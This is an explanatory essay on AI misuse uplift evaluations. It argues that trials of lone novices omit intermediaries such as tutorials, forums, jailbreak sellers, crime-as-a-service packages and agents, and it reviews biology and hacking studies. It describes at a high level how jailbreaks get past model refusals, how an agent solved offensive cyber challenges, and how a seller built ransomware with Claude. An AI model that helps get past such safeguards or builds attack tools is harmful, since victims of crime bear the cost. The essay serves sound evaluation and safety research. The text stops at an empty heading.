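# AI misuse uplift evaluations and the tutorials, communities and services around the model

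## What an uplift evaluation measures, and who stands between a model and its misuser

An uplift evaluation tests how much an AI model helps people carry out a harmful task. Developers and governments use these evaluations, mainly for weapons and hacking, to judge whether a model is safe to release. Most of them test one person working alone with a chatbot. For example, someone who cannot program but wants a program that steals passwords would have to phrase the request, deal with refusals, run the code and work out why it fails. The same person could instead pay a monthly fee for a service that a stranger has built on a model. The stranger has already chosen the model, found a way past its refusals and tested the output, and answers messages when customers get stuck, so the customer only has to fill in a form. Even if the model is the same in both cases, a test of the lone user is weak evidence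 of how much it helps the paying customer.

### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

Uplift is how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with a stated alternative. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this change, usually by randomly assigning participants to a control arm, which works without the model, or a treatment arm, which has it. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a model on their own may also be more skilled or determined.

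If 10% of the control arm and 30% of the treatment arm complete the task, uplift is 20 percentage points. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, which here is 3. A ratio lets readers compare tasks with different scoring, but it hides the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give 3. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people an ability they lacked.

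Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for changes between one model version and the next, with no human in the comparison. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because some studies find no gain. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such experiments.

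Measured uplift depends heavily on the alternative the model is compared with. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control arm to basic internet search or other non-AI tools, while others give it human experts or different software. One of their interviewees, citing studies of the AI coding assistant Copilot, noted that programmers already had autocompletion, so Copilot's effect is relative to autocompletion.

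The baseline that researchers test can also differ from the one they state. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets out Amazon's method for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It defines material uplift as the gain over what a person could achieve with public resources, including community forums. The control group had internet access through a traditional search engine. A search engine leads to forum pages, but reading an old thread is not the same as posting a question, hearing what went wrong and trying again. An exercise of one or two planning sessions probably leaves little time for that.

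The treatment arm raises the same problem. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that uplift is highly sensitive to participants' training with the model, the software and workflows around it, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and repeated practice. An outsider could supply any of these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both arms in the example above also receive a paid course, while the model and the participants stay the same. If the course explains most of what the model would have explained, the control arm might rise from 10% to 28% and the treatment arm only from 30% to 33%, an uplift of 5 points. If the course instead teaches people how to use the model well, the control arm might stay at 10% while the treatment arm reaches 60%, an uplift of 50 points.

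*Principles and Guidelines* offers a check for a finished study, which is that a sound result should fit into one sentence naming the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the comparison and the study period. Outside help affects the access and the comparison. It also affects the study period, because finding a mentor or a reliable seller may take longer than the trial lasts.

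### Who counts as a novice

A novice is a person without training in the harmful task, but published definitions are looser and differ from one another. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues required participants in the chemical and biological scenarios to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a basic background, so a biology graduate could fit Anthropic's description and still be over-qualified for Amazon's study. The developer Magic is unusually specific about hacking and describes a talented computer science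 undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. None of the descriptions Zhang collected mentions tools or help the person might buy.

Being new to the task is also different from being new to AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but said the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A trial that recruits people new to both will therefore tend to find less uplift than one that recruits experienced chatbot users who are new only to the task. A good tutorial might shorten the learning period, and a well-built service might make it unnecessary.

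### Benchmarks, red-teaming and the decisions at stake

Researchers use two other methods alongside uplift studies, automated benchmarks and expert red-teaming. Automated benchmarks put questions or tasks to the model and score the answers; one that Zhang describes has 322 virology questions written by PhD-level specialists. Benchmarks are fast and repeatable, but they don't involve a human user. This is true even of more conversational tests. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents one that asks a model for criminal assistance over several successive prompts. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful output from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues object that these exercises stop once the harmful content appears, and that the reports rarely include what the same people could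 have done with a web search. An uplift study supplies that comparison, which is why the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) classes it as a form of field testing. Uplift studies take more time and money, since researchers must recruit new people to repeat a study on a newer model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, consider human trials most useful where other tests leave it unclear how much a model would help a particular kind of offender.

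Developers use the results to help decide how to release a model. Many large developers have published if-then commitments, under which they add safeguards, limit access to verified users or withhold a model from the public if it crosses a capability threshold. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from general release over cybersecurity concerns. Shah and colleagues define their thresholds relative to existing tools, so testing whether a model crosses one means measuring uplift. The stakes are highest for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

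A decision about releasing a model depends on how people will use it later, but a trial mostly measures how they use it now. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies blur two questions: how well people use AI for a task today, and how well they would use it some years after launch, once they had become much better at it. Part of that improvement could come from people who build tools for others. Shah and colleagues want developers to test a model with as much prompting, tuning and added software as a motivated bad actor would apply, and they cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which such techniques raised performance up to twentyfold. A novice in a trial is unlikely to manage that work alone, but a seller needs to do it only once for all customers.

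### Four kinds of intermediary

An intermediary is any person, text, community, tool or service that stands between a model and the person who misuses it and makes the misuse easier. A package is what an intermediary supplies in a form a novice can use, such as a course, a script, a tuned model or a hosted service. The definition of an intermediary does not require criminal intent. A public guide to writing prompts or ordinary commercial software qualifies if an offender relies on it.

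It helps to sort intermediaries by what they supply rather than who they are, because one seller may offer a course, a chat group and an account. The obstacles a novice faces are a lack of knowledge (of what the steps are), skill (to carry them out), time, access (to a model that will answer), confidence (to start and keep going) and trust (in a seller, a partner or an output that the novice cannot check).

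| Kind | Examples | Obstacles it mainly removes | What the novice still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Tutorials, courses, manuals | Knowledge, some time | Practise, and carry out each step |
| People | Forums, mentors, partners | Skill, confidence, trust | Find them and gain their acceptance |
| Access | Resold accounts, ways round refusals | Access | Ask useful questions and judge the answers |
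| Finished tools and services | Tuned models, apps, bots | Skill, time, often knowledge | Pay, and trust the seller |

Instruction can help a lot when the task itself consists of words. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes the syndicates behind romance-baiting scams, in which workers build a false relationship with a victim to get money. The syndicates recruit and train large workforces, and most of the work follows written playbooks, so workers do not have to invent the manipulation themselves. Instruction helps less with laboratory work, because part of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and can hardly put into writing.

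People can give help that a manual can't. A mentor can see a mistake and correct it, and a partner can take over the step. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied nearly 98,000 AI-related discussion threads from underground forums and concluded that newcomers to cybercrime value the social connections and shared identity as much as the knowledge. Other people can also raise or lower a person's confidence. When one forum user posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware, another replied that a threat analyst would celebrate seeing work like this.

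Access is the narrowest kind of help. A resold account can get a user past a ban, a price or a usage limit, and a jailbreak is an input or setup that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, but from late 2024 jailbreaks for the mainstream models had become hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Part of a supplier's service is therefore keeping jailbreaks up to date. Access doesn't help users understand what the model gives them. One forum user pointed out that a person who does not know how code works cannot tell which part broke, and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it.

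Finished tools and services take over most of the remaining work. According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers first offered tools that were hard to use, a second market grew up in helping customers configure them, and producers then found it more profitable to rent out the tool and the help together. This is crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and labour to customers who lack the skill to produce them. Such a product can use AI without the customer ever typing a prompt. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, reported that malicious actors are already building AI into toolkits and selling these as services. Buyers still have to decide which products to trust, and a novice will struggle to tell a capable one from an ordinary chatbot under a new name.

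### Two opposed expectations

If a trial leaves all of this out, its uplift estimate, and the judgement of risk based on it, could plausibly be too high or too low.

Leaving out the services around a model may hide risk. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the press release for a large international review, reports that underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that reduce the skill an attack requires. If so, a study that compares novices using chatbots with novices using the internet, such as the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), measures what beginners can get out of a model by themselves but misses what they could do with a product that a skilled person had built on it.

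The other is that intermediaries already supply most of what novices need, so the model adds little, and a trial that compares it with a search engine alone exaggerates its effect. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled forum members benefited little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. Forum posts are imperfect evidence, and they admit that people who use the tools well may have reasons to keep quiet. But they argue that a repeatable method for gaining skill through AI would bring its owner status and customers, so far more signs of it should have appeared by December 2025, when their main sample ends.

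Evidence that offenders use AI does not show which of these views is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations, but leaves open whether it has increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, because causation is hard to establish. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* bases its account of AI use on interviews with 34 insiders, all of whom mentioned AI in their daily operations, but those operations still rely heavily on coerced human labour. It would be more informative to compare people who have both the package and the model with people who have only the package. The result may differ between crimes, since ready-made scripts exist for some tasks and not for others.

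## How to check what a published study allowed and what it shut out

A study can be informative about intermediaries even if its researchers never set out to test them, as long as the reader can work out what help the participants had. That information is usually in the methods section or an appendix rather than the abstract. Nine questions cover most of it:

1. Who took part? Look for training in the task, experience with AI, and skills that carry over, such as programming.
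2. What training in using AI did they get, and did both arms get it?
3. How long did they work, over how many days, and could they study between sessions?
4. Could they ask a person for help, including the study's own staff?
5. Could they post on forums and send messages, or only read what others had written?
6. Could they watch videos or follow courses?
7. Could they work together or share results?
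8. Could they use ready-made tools, such as existing scripts, specialised software or AI agents?
9. Did the models refuse requests, or had the researchers switched refusals off?

Each answer can be yes, no or not stated, and "not stated" should not count as a no. If a paper never mentions messaging, for example, some participants may have asked a friend. It also helps to check whether both arms had the same rules and whether participants used what the rules allowed.

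Researchers can have good reason to restrict what participants use. If the control arm can send messages, a friend may paste the question into a chatbot, which gives the control arm indirect access to the model. But every restriction narrows the range of real offenders to whom the result applies.

### Four studies of novices with 2025 models

Two of the four studies took place in real laboratories. The larger was a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The smaller was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe it mainly as a test of whether such experiments are feasible.

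The other two studies involved only computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and coding problems. Most of the team worked at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested beginners on hacking tasks. A "script kiddie" is a low-skill, opportunistic attacker who traditionally relies on programs written by others.

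| Question | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience | 57 biology novices, 47 of them able to program | 10 Los Alamos staff with no laboratory experience | 38 novices |
| AI training | Four hours for both arms | None described | Encouragement to use the model's research mode | Not in abstract |
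| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, no homework | Up to 13 hours a task | Two attempts of about three days each | Not in abstract |
| Asking people | No | No outsiders, because the questions were confidential | Yes, experts helped those who got stuck | Not in abstract |
| Posting and messaging | No, forums were read-only | No, for the same reason | Not stated | Not in abstract |
| Videos | Yes | Yes, through the open web | Yes, any online material | Not in abstract |
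| Pooling work | No | Not stated | No | Not in abstract |
| Ready-made tools | Equipped laboratory, chatbots from three developers, other AI tools blocked | Several chatbots, an AI research tool, a published paper for one task | Laboratory materials and one chatbot | Code written by models |
| Refusals | Safety classifiers off | On | Not stated | Models rarely refused |

A reader who looks only for rules about forums could miss restrictions that were written for another purpose but still shut forums out. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to keep the questions confidential so that the answers would not leak, which also ruled out asking a forum or a friend who knew some biology.

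### People who had to work alone, and people who got help

For the Active Site trial, researchers recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many had more background in the subject than in lab work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a control arm with internet access and 77 to a treatment arm that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each person could work for up to 156 hours.

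The five tasks together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had to measure out small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. For each task they got a goal but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The laboratory was ready for use, so the trial did not test whether novices could set one up or obtain the materials.

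The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people in the treatment arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers chose the sample size expecting far higher success rates, 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

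Other measures favoured the models. In the treatment arm, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the control arm, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Those who succeeded in the treatment arm also did so about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the treatment arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models may therefore have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

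All these figures describe people who had nobody to ask for help, because the researchers wanted to simulate a novice learning laboratory skills without outside assistance. Staff taught safety but gave no technical guidance. The researchers banned email, chatrooms and messaging apps, and used technical blocks to help enforce the ban. Participants could read forums such as Reddit but could not post, comment or vote.

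The rules applied to both arms, so they don't bias the comparison. But because of them, the trial doesn't show how much the model would help someone with a mentor. A mentor could have made the model more useful or left it with little to add.

The researchers at Los Alamos were less strict. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Participants worked separately because the researchers had a lone attacker in mind and wanted to prevent copying. But an expert offered help to anyone who got stuck, for example with wording another prompt, and people who failed got brief guidance before a second attempt.

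On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the totals were four and three, though a chemical analysis confirmed the protein in only three and two of those cases, respectively. The gap in completion shrank from 40 percentage points to 20 after people received expert advice. This could be because an expert can supply some of what the model supplies, or because people learn from their first failure. With groups of five, a single person accounts for 20 points, so I would not draw any conclusion from the size of the change.

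The pilot shows how easily human help gets into a study whose stated comparison is the internet with and without AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that the control group's success rate is not a true baseline, because they had decided to help people who were stuck. They also note that AI use by groups matters for other kinds of threat, but their design could not test group use.

### Videos, and four hours of AI training

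Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial could watch videos, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration conveys some tacit knowledge better than text does, such as how to keep a sample sterile or what healthy cells look like. People would otherwise learn these things from a mentor. Participants in the control arm also succeeded at growing cells much more often than the researchers had anticipated, and they take this as a challenge to the assumption that the task is hard without a mentor.

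The YouTube finding is easy to overstate because it comes from exit surveys, which record what people found helpful, not what made them succeed. People in the treatment arm could also credit different chatbots, so YouTube could rank above each chatbot without ranking above all of them combined. The researchers found no sign that the models' effect on the cell-growing task varied with how much people searched YouTube, but this test was exploratory and covered only that task.

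Both arms of the trial had free video instruction, which is an intermediary, so the results show what models add for people who can already watch someone do the work. A trial that allowed only written sources would measure something different, even if its report also called the control condition "internet access".

Both arms also received training in AI. Before random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, with exercises on prompting, working with images and documents, and dealing with false answers. The examples were general and not taken from the study's tasks. The course gave everyone at least some familiarity with chatbots, but four hours is little preparation for eight weeks of unfamiliar work.

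Participants' use of the models ranged from almost no tokens (words or parts of words) to 1.4 million. About 40% of the treatment arm never uploaded an image, although they could have shown the model a photograph of their cells. People who used the models more were not measurably more successful at growing cells. Between the second and the eighth week, people in the treatment arm came to think that the models were helping them less, while people in the control arm became more convinced that models would have helped.

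In their discussion, the researchers offer two explanations for why models that do so well on biology tests helped participants so little. One is that experts write the test questions in expert vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The other is that elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do, may take more prompting skill than participants had or could gain in four hours. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and they suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials. They conclude that tests may overestimate how much models help untrained novices, and that their own trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

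They also say that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate for tools built on the models. Citing the trial as evidence that packaged services add little risk therefore goes beyond what its researchers claim.

The later paper *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) complicates the point about proficiency. It reports that SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. The original paper had already reported this for DNA assembly, where the treatment arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control arm but got them right at a similar rate.

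If the model was wrong, a course in prompting might not have helped much, but a biologist who checked the answers or a better model could have. The review found that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same work. An estimate of what intermediaries could add to a 2025 model may therefore be out of date for later models, which no longer make some of the mistakes that an expert would have had to catch.

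### Why models alone often did better than the people using them

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But METR (2026), an evaluation organisation that took part in the Active Site trial, points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use that ability to do laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues looked at an intermediate step, whether novices can use such a model to answer questions correctly.

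Ten of their participants had mostly non-technical backgrounds, such as English, film or psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and typically did one long coding problem each, either with or without models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Some participants, though new to biology, had previously tested language models or written prompts, professionally or otherwise.

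Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper labels the interval an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the two success rates. After adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly 3.5 times as high. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with models scored 28%, while experts with only the internet scored 22%.

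Yet the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices had access to better answers than the ones they submitted. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 61% and 42%.

Part of the reason may be that participants trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Although checking is generally sensible, a person who knows no biology has little to check an answer against and may reject a correct one.

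This leaves room for an intermediary. A teacher could tell novices which model to use for which kind of question and when to accept its answer. Someone who can program could build a tool that passes the question to the model and returns the answer, so that the novice needs no extra skill and has no chance to spoil the answer.

But the study does not show that this would succeed, since none of the participants had a tutor, a course or a tool of this kind. It is also easier to use a model well on a test than in real life, because the question is already written and an answer key shows afterwards which model was best. Offenders have to work out what to ask, and sellers can check the advice only by trying it out, which is simple for a computer program but slow and difficult for a laboratory procedure. Even with a perfect answer, the novice still has to do the physical work.

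On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, removing the person would have lowered the score from 28% for novices with models to 21% for the best model alone. The gap on the other tests is not a firm upper limit on what an intermediary could add, because a good tool might also improve on a model's first answer. I read the gap as evidence that novices waste some of what a model can do, not as an estimate of how much an intermediary would recover.

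One result in the same study suggests the opposite. For a long virology design problem, the researchers gave participants a published paper describing the relevant method. The control group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%, making this the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper in hand, participants only had to read rather than search the literature. If so, one well-chosen document provided most of the help that the models would otherwise have given. However, nobody attempted the problem without the paper, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

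### Refusals, ready-made tools and newer models

The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen out dangerous requests. In effect, the researchers gave participants what a seller of jailbreaks provides, so the trial already covers that kind of intermediary. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, but 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no indication that they had trouble getting past them. A supplier of unrestricted access would have added little in either study.

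A later trial of hacking was different. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 for RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Someone selling access could have saved them time, but we can't tell from the trial whether more of them would have succeeded.

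The question of ready-made tools is also sharpest in hacking studies. Che and colleagues tested 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with code from mid-2025 models got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which compared results task by task, was less clear. A randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of doing better than one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% means no difference. Among people who worked under both conditions, the weaker performers gained most.

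The 0.88-step estimate is hard to interpret without knowing what the control group could download. A script kiddie's realistic alternative to AI-written code is often a finished program. If the control group had to write its own code, the study measured how much models help people who write code instead of downloading it. Experts had also divided each task into steps they judged feasible. If participants saw those steps, they already had much of what a tutorial offers. The abstract omits both details, as well as the hours participants had and any AI training they received. For a reader interested in intermediaries, these details matter more than the estimate.

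Aguirre and colleagues found mostly insignificant uplift. On the easiest of their three simulated attacks, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for more technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which the researchers attributed to some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. A beginners' course or an encouraging forum might provide the same benefits, but the trial had no group that received either.

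These participants had chatbots, which give advice that the user must then act on. Some of the same researchers later returned to the challenges with a ready-made agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, a commercial tool that writes and runs programs itself, with models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

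Researchers operated the agent in the retest, so it was not a second human trial, and the target systems had no defenders who might have noticed the attack. Both the model and the software around it had improved since the first trial, so the retest cannot separate the tool's effect from the model's. Even so, it is a strong reason to ask which tools a study allowed. An insignificant result for people with 2025 chatbots is poor evidence about people with 2026 agents. The intermediary here is an ordinary commercial product, with no criminal seller involved.

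Later human studies still provide little data on intermediaries. In Amazon's 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write attack plans in sessions of a few hours, so the study tested planning but not execution. A hacking competition was more realistic in one respect, because people worked in teams. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams became considerably more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

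Nobody assigned those teams at random, so the ones with agents may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. But the result need not contradict the RAND retest, because an agent may do well when it is left to finish a task and worse when inexperienced people keep steering it. Similarly, the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored higher without their users. A trial could test this by giving some novices an agent they control and others a tool that needs no decisions from them.

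## How to tell whether the omission makes risk look smaller or larger

A trial without intermediaries can measure exactly what its researchers intended and still mislead someone deciding whether to release a model. That person wants to know how much more often offenders will succeed after the release, which depends on what offenders already use and what sellers will make next.

### Three effects of the same model

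People use the word "uplift" for three quantities that can differ widely:

- Isolated effect: success with the model alone, minus success with neither model nor package.
- Fixed-package effect: success with the model and an existing package, minus success with that package alone.
- Total effect: success after the release, once intermediaries have built on the model, minus success over the same period if nobody had released it.

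Researchers measure both the isolated effect and the fixed-package effect by holding the package at some level (none, or an existing one) and changing only access to the model. Statisticians call the result a controlled direct effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) points out that this effect can depend on the level at which researchers hold the other factor, even if the treatment has no influence on that factor. So two trials of the same model, one with a course in both arms and one without, can produce different results without either being wrong.

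The total effect also includes the model's changes to the package. Sellers use the new model to rewrite the course or build a better tool, which makes the new package a mediator, a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education research, one variable raises another by 0.35 standard deviations directly and by 0.13 through a mediator, for a total of 0.48. An analyst who controls for the mediator finds only 0.35. Researchers who want the total effect make the same mistake if they give the new package to both arms. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) likewise notes that an effect measured with the mediator held fixed cannot include the indirect part.

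Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a real case of such a package: ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, that a seller made with Claude. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the packages sold for $400 to $1,200, and the seller appeared to depend on AI to develop them. Buyers don't need Claude to use the ransomware, so if researchers gave it to both arms of a study and Claude to only one, they might find almost no uplift. But if the seller could not have written the ransomware without Claude, the whole package is an effect of the model.

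### Two invented cases, and a mixed one

The success rates below are invented. In the complement case, the old package might be a course on splitting a task into pieces a chatbot can handle. In the substitute case, it might be a finished program that already performs most of the task.

| | Complement | Substitute | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Model alone | 4% | 8% | 8% |
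| Old package alone | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Old package and model | 16% | 21% | 21% |
| New package built with the model | 30% | 21% | 40% |
| Isolated effect | 2 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Fixed-package effect | 6 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| Total effect | 20 points | 1 point | 20 points |

In the complement case, a study of the model alone measures a gain of 2 percentage points, a tenth of the real change. The old package alone adds 8 points, but the model and the old package together add 14, so their interaction adds 4. The rest of the change comes from the new package, which raises success from 16% to 30%.

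Ratios can hide the fact that the model adds more successes among people who have a package. The model doubles the success rate for people without a package (2% to 4%) but multiplies it by only 1.6 for people with one (10% to 16%), so a reader who compares ratios would conclude that the package makes the model less useful. The percentage-point increase matters more for the number of crimes. Among 1,000 people who try, the model adds 20 successes without the package and 60 with it.

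Suppose the new package also works for customers without access to the model, and 26% of them succeed. A trial that gives the new package to both arms would find 30% success with the model and 26% without it, an uplift of 4 points, when the real change is 20 points.

Because the model and the package interact, the share of the 20-point total effect that belongs to each depends on the order in which one adds them. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that the total effect exactly equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Replacing the old package with the new one, without the model, adds 16 points, and taking the model away from people who have the new package changes success by −4 points, so the total is 16 − (−4) = 20. This supports assigning 16 points to the package, but starting from the fixed-package effect of 6 points leaves only 14 for it. The total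 is 20 in either order, so it is the safer figure for a release decision.

In the substitute case, the isolated study overstates the model's effect. The model alone adds 6 points and the other resource alone adds 18, for a sum of 24, but people with both gain only 19, so the interaction effect is −5. For people who already have the other resource, the model therefore adds 1 point, not the 6 that the study reports. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a framework that guards against this error. Under this framework, anyone who claims that an open-weight model adds risk should first describe the risk and the defences that exist without it, since the model may duplicate an existing risk.

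In the mixed case, adding today's packages to a trial makes it more realistic but makes its forecast worse. The old program leaves little for the model to add, but sellers then use the model to build a much better program. A trial with the old program in both arms measures an uplift of 1 point, while the isolated study measures 6 and the true figure is 20. The trial includes the model's existing competition but leaves out what people will build with the model.

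The baseline also changes, because sellers would keep improving their packages without the new model, including by using models that are already out. If the old package in the complement case would have reached 13% that way, the total effect is 17 points, not 20. The right comparison is with the packages people would have had by then, which nobody can observe directly.

### More people may try

All the figures so far are success rates. A model, or a service built on it, may also increase the number of attempts, because more people think they can carry out the crime or because each person can try more often.

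Suppose attempts rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the success rate rises from 10% to 30%, as in the complement case. Successes rise sixfold, from 100 to 600, because the success rate triples and attempts double. Since these factors multiply, logarithms give a fair way to divide the increase between them. The success rate accounts for log 3 / log 6, or 61%, and attempts for the other 39%.

So even a trial that measured the success rates perfectly would miss 39% of the increase on this scale. It would miss more in plain numbers, because applying its result to last year's 1,000 attempts would give 200 extra successes, when the actual number is 500. The isolated study's 2 points would give only 20.

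*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides risk in this way for nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It calls the change in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and the change in the total number of attempts "volume uplift". No single factor dominated across the nine risk models. Volume uplift was largest for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and for data breaches.

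These results are illustrative. For eight of the nine models, language models simulating experts estimated AI's effect, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Human experts also assessed the ninth model, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Reach is therefore important but hard to estimate, and a trial provides almost no information about it because the researchers decide how many people take part.

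Risk models can leave reach out too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as the risk with an AI assistant minus the risk without it, and assumes the same fixed number of attempts in both cases. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, but says a developer can choose cautious values. With the numbers above, the developer would have to assume 2,500 attempts in both cases to get 500 extra successes. Assuming 1,000 gives 200, and even assuming 2,000 gives only 400, because it treats the newcomers as people who would have tried anyway.

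Newcomers may also be worse at the task than the people who tried before. If 1,000 newcomers succeed 10% of the time and the original 1,000 people succeed 30% of the time, the total is 400 successes and the average success rate is 20%. Multiplying a trial's success rate by a forecast of attempts is safe only if the trial's participants resemble the people the model will attract.

Reach can matter in the substitute case as well, because a model that barely helps any individual offender could still double the amount of crime. If the model makes the old program cheaper or easier to find, attempts might double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the success rate rises only from 20% to 21%. Successes would then go from 200 to 420, and the higher success rate would account for about 7% of that increase in logarithmic terms.

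### Who gets the credit

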